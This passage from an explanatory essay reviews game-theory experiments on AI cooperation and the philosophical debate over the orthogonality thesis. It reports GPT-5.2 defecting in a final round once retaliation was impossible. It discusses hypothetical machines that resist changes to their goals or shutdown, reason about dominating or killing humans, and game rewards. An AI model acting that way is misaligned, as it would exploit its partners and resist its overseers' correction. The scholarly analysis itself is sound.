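Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. This case is extreme because Liu and colleagues chose the hardest game for each model, but they found a similar tendency more generally. The models often used their reasoning to list past betrayals.

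Reasoning about the future had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, regardless of the choices, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have simply learned to cooperate, which would make it easy to exploit.

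Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, more directly separates short-sighted reasoning from planning. A player that predicts only its partner's next move will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever it predicts. If the game is likely to last, a player that reasons further, inferring that its partner is using grim trigger and comparing plans for many rounds, will cooperate as a result.

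Kang's planning agent guesses its partner's strategy, favouring guesses that fit the play so far, and then looks for the plan that does best against that strategy. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game under certain assumptions, including that they gave the partner's true strategy some probability from the start. In tests with Qwen 3.5-27B, inferring the partner's strategy and planning ahead kept cooperation going in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but predicting only the partner's next move did not.

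The proof guarantees stability, which isn't always good for everyone, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. Kang notes that pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating. The sellers are then cooperating, but their customers pay more.

### Judging a partner and playing the last round

De Melo and colleagues tested how well models distinguish generous partners from extortionate ones by having them play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners of each kind. The generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The extortionate one exploited the model often and cooperated just enough to keep it cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated with generous partners 91 per cent of the time and with extortionate ones 18 per cent. The newer reasoning models weren't less cooperative overall than their predecessors.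 They cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o and 57 per cent for Claude 3.5.

The researchers also told the models whether their partner had a good or bad reputation, and showed them a picture of the partner's face after each round. Some partners looked regretful after exploiting the model, and others looked pleased. The older models cooperated more with partners whose expressions suggested goodwill. Expressions made no significant difference overall among the newer models, although Gemini 3 responded to them a little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described one cheating partner's regret as encouraging, but retaliated anyway. That seems wise, since Frank's argument depends on faces being hard to control, and a program can display any expression.

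These experiments didn't test whether models that are better at inferring a partner's intentions, which is part of theory of mind, also deceive more. Agents in Yadav's imaginary company could send false information without penalty, but the automated tests counted false, withheld and late information together. Researchers could adapt Ding's experiment with three-year-olds by training a model to work out what its partners believe and then testing whether it deceives them more, helps them more, or both.

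The models differed most in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. GPT-5.2 behaved like Hume's knave, keeping up a profitable partnership until it had nothing more to gain. Claude behaved like one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

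Companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. But the contrast between Claude and GPT-5.2 fits the orthogonality thesis, the idea that equally able agents can pursue quite different goals. Both models cooperated in every harmony game and distinguished generous partners from extortionate ones, so a difference in understanding probably doesn't explain why only one of them cheated at the end.

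## The dispute over whether general intelligence revises bad goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Under this view, which he called the orthogonality thesis, a machine could be brilliant and want only to make as many paperclips as possible. Equally intelligent minds could therefore differ far more in their goals than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 seem to.

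Such a machine might be excellent at working out how a group should behave for everyone's good, since it might need human staff or trust. But it would use this skill only when that led to more paperclips. If Bostrom is right, the definition claim could be true without ensuring that an intelligent agent will cooperate.

Bostrom defines intelligence instrumentally, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any goal, just as a route planner can guide a driver to a hospital or to a bank he intends to rob. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

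The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with bad goals, not that such combinations are common or easy to build. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version using the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would pursue any reward extremely well but needs too much computation to build. Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI cannot revise the reward it pursues, which makes it a poor guide to what an agent would do if it could question its goals.

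### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

The orthogonality thesis is one premise of a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. The other premise is that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Together, the premises imply that such machines could have goals that lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, because it would have to outdo people in nearly every area of thought. People can think about whether their goals are worth having, so this machine could too. The orthogonality thesis, however, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. Müller and Cannon therefore think the two premises can't be combined to support the argument's conclusion.

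They argue that using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't solve the problem. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they aren't dangerous because their reasoning is limited to the game.

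A Go program would have to take a wider view of its problem to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon list 14 thoughts that such a program might have. People who accept the standard argument seem to assume that the program could have four of these thoughts but not the other ten. The table paraphrases some from each group.

| Supposedly open to the machine | Supposedly closed to it |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
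| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things equal. |
| Dominating the world would help me achieve my goals. | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate others' rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to its situation would stop before reaching the thoughts on the right. In their example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

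### How far a wider view reaches

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) denies that the standard argument contains this flaw. He thinks all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't find any aspect of it that doesn't serve some goal. On this view, even the Go machine's broadest reasoning serves its goal of winning.

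Häggström distinguishes two senses in which a thought could be open to a machine. The machine might be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it might also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them. But greater intelligence doesn't make an agent more likely to accept every thought it considers. For example, it makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

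Häggström argues that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leading to more wins". If keeping a promise doesn't affect the number of wins, it isn't better in that sense, and an intelligent machine would see this.

This explains well why the machine would stop short of ethics. It considers bribery because bribery helps it win, and its goal gives it no similar reason to care about honour. The adult who lets the child win already wants the child to be happy. Even the general retreats to win the war. She could ask whether the war is just, but she can be good at winning it without asking.

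But Häggström assumes that "better" has no meaning apart from the machine's own goal. If some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, the machine would be making a mistake by keeping a bad one. His defence therefore depends partly on whether there are moral truths of that kind, as he recognises.

Müller and Cannon also point out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that some intelligent agents can revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis would be false only if very intelligent agents with bad goals nearly always had to revise them.

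### Why an agent might keep a bad goal

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung concedes more to Müller and Cannon than Häggström does. He grants that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions, write excellent ethics papers and be able to reconsider its goals. But he argues that it would usually have no reason to change them, because it would judge the change by the goals it already had.

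Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, and his old team would be less likely to win. That change would be bad by the standard of his present goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that if a powerful agent went from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips therefore has a reason to prevent the change.

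*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. This seems right about goals that fade, but it is less convincing about a machine that decides to rewrite its goal of making paperclips, because the machine makes that decision while it still wants paperclips and can foresee that there will be fewer of them.

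Sometimes an agent has a reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a machine that is more powerful than the paperclip machine, wants to preserve ecosystems, and can read the paperclip machine's code. It threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip machine agrees because agreeing leads to more paperclips.

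Bostrom describes a more peaceful case, in which an agent might miss good deals because others don't trust it to do its part. It could benefit from making it a final goal to keep its commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal. The agent would then be close to one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, so the case supports the success claim only under the same conditions.

Dung still has to explain why people revise their goals more freely. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. Nearly everything people say they live for would then be a means to something else, which is hard to believe of someone who gives up a career to look after a stranger's child. He also suggests, more plausibly, that the goals of people and machines may arise in different ways.

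### Agents with several goals or unclear ones

Dung's reply is strongest when an agent has one clear goal. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict. Suppose a machine that schedules hospital appointments has two final goals, to keep the average wait short and to keep the longest wait short. It can choose from three timetables.

| Timetable | Average wait | Longest wait |
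|---|---|---|
| A | 10 days | 60 days |
| B | 14 days | 25 days |
| C | 16 days | 30 days |

B is better than C by both standards, so the machine won't choose C. Its choice between A and B depends on how it weighs the two goals. If cutting the average wait by one day counts as much as cutting the longest wait by five, A scores 5 × 10 + 60 = 110 and B scores 5 × 14 + 25 = 95. The lower score is better, so the machine chooses B.

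With a fixed weight like this, the two goals act as a single goal, and Dung's reply still applies. If the machine changed the weight from five to ten, A would score 160 and B 165, so it would choose A. But A is the worse timetable under the current weight, so the machine has a reason not to change it.

But a machine might have both goals and no settled way to weigh them. It then has to adopt a weight before it can choose between A and B, and its old goals don't determine which weight. Dung's reply doesn't apply here, because neither choice serves the old goals worse overall. The machine might consider what patients deserve, or it might choose at random.

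A machine can also reflect on what an unclear goal means. If its goal were to treat patients fairly, it would have to work out what fairness requires, and a better understanding could greatly change its behaviour. One could call this a new goal or a clearer view of the old one. Häggström chooses the second description for a paperclip machine that switched to something worthier, saying its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something better. But almost any change of goal could be redescribed in this way, and he admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular.

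People are more like the second hospital machine than the paperclip machine. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what their goals are. Häggström considers this a kind of confusion, not a sign of greater intelligence. Either way, Dung's reply is weakest for the agents that most resemble people.

Agents that reflect on their goals start from what they already care about, so reflection may make them more consistent without making them good. For example, a gangster torn between profit and loyalty to his gang might think hard about the conflict and become a more loyal gangster.

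### Moral truths and the motive to act on them

Another defense of the link between intelligence and good goals is that knowing what is right makes an agent want to do it. Kant held that more rational beings better understand what morality requires and are more strongly moved to do it. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, learning that the kitchen floor is wet makes Dana walk carefully only because she doesn't want to fall. Likewise, learning that she ought to mop it will move her only if she cares about doing what she ought.

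Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate an agent by themselves, the agent could have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might also be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or have a mind that contains nothing like human beliefs and desires.

For intelligence to guarantee good goals, Häggström thinks three things would have to be true:

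- There are objective moral truths, as moral realism holds.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them. This is a strong form of internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates.

Häggström doubts that all three are true, but accepts that most of his argument would fail if they were. Even then, people might not like the result. He describes a possibility Bostrom raised, that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this might replace people with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than they do.

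In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would favour both. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

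Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't show that general intelligence revises bad goals. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but have no wish to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words, not sincerely judging that anything is right or wrong. They would say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips.

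A defender of Müller and Cannon could answer that a machine unable to make sincere moral judgements isn't fully intelligent, since it lacks something that people have. But this makes moral motivation part of intelligence by definition, as Sternberg does with good conduct. The machine would be just as good at planning and persuading whether or not we called it fully intelligent.

Some contributors to internet forums argue that a mind able to learn mathematics would learn moral truths too. They point out that people discover facts about numbers by reasoning, even though nobody can see or touch a number. They conclude that a far more intelligent mind should be able to discover that suffering matters and paperclips don't.

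They support this with Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and they expect a sufficiently rational mind to give it up. Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational but could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at predicting and planning.

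The comparison with mathematics is also weak because mathematical mistakes often lead to contradictions, which a reasoner can notice and correct. Neither wanting only paperclips nor the man's indifference to Tuesdays involves a contradiction, so a search for inconsistencies wouldn't remove either. Even if reasoning can also reveal moral truths directly, as some realists believe, the paperclip machine would still need a motive to act on them.

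### Whether bad goals become less likely

A very intelligent agent with terrible goals may be possible but rare. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a machine that lacked moral sensitivity would probably have other weaknesses. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, but O'Boyle's meta-analysis found no consistent relationship between intelligence and psychopathy.

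Dung also mentions that very few of the twentieth century's greatest scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings good goals, because many of those scientists were Jewish and had urgent reasons of their own to oppose the regime.

The way companies train machines gives some support to the other side. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that increase it. Dung points out that researchers can train programs to pursue more or less any reward, including silly ones. Some programs trained to play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. But these are narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether a machine trained on an arbitrary reward could learn to handle a wide range of real problems.

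Jessica Taylor takes an intermediate position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, arguing that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. This contradicts a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, according to which building an intelligent agent with one goal is no harder than building one with another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself.

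Taylor argues that agents describe their goals in terms of how they think the world works. Suppose a man wants above all to keep the same atoms, because he thinks they make him the same person. If he learns that atoms of one kind are interchangeable, he may no longer know what he wanted. Likewise, a machine that came to understand physics far better than people do might find that "paperclip" no longer referred to a natural category.

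Another argument is that intelligent agents tend to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. A cleverer agent would notice it was losing money and change its preferences. Taylor adds that human brains don't seem to keep values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

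These are good reasons to doubt that goals and intelligence are fully independent. They don't show that goals improve, since a machine's goal of making paperclips can be perfectly consistent. Taylor says that superintelligent machines need not be good. He guesses that the truth is much closer to full convergence than to independence, but admits that it isn't clear how to measure this.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's point and doubts that a goal as simple as making paperclips would survive open-ended reflection. Whether the goal survives probably depends on why the agent reflects. Dung's reply applies if the agent reflects only to make more paperclips. An agent that is also curious about what is worth wanting already has a goal besides making paperclips.

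Häggström pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. Under the orthogonality thesis, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If moral truths compel every intelligent agent, it always settles at the same point. There might instead be a limited number of points where it can settle, some good and some bad, and the agent's first goals would determine which one it reaches. Two equally intelligent agents could then both improve their goals by their own standards, yet only one of them might end up willing to cooperate with people.

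### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect an intelligent machine to be morally good. Myers and Everett (2026) tested this in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, which reports nine studies with 3,895 people, mainly in Britain. In one study, 362 people read about either a person called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

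The participants rated Tom or OmegaAI from 1 to 7 before and after the change. The table shows roughly how much the ratings rose.

| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of morality | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Motivation to act morally | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with greater intelligence improving moral understanding, since an agent that understands the world better may well understand morality better. It gives no reason to expect greater moral motivation. Yet people thought that a more intelligent OmegaAI would care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm. In another study, 365 people said directly how they expected greater intelligence to change Tom, a person, or OmegaAI, a machine. They again expected moral understanding and motivation to increase, this time by similar amounts for Tom and OmegaAI. They also expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become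 more trustworthy and more dangerous.

These results are evidence only about people's intuitions. Participants judged short descriptions of an imaginary machine, and Myers and Everett say the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. People may be relying on their experience with other people, since they made a similar inference about Tom.

Experience of current AI could also mislead people. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If people credit intelligence instead, they may see less need for that training.
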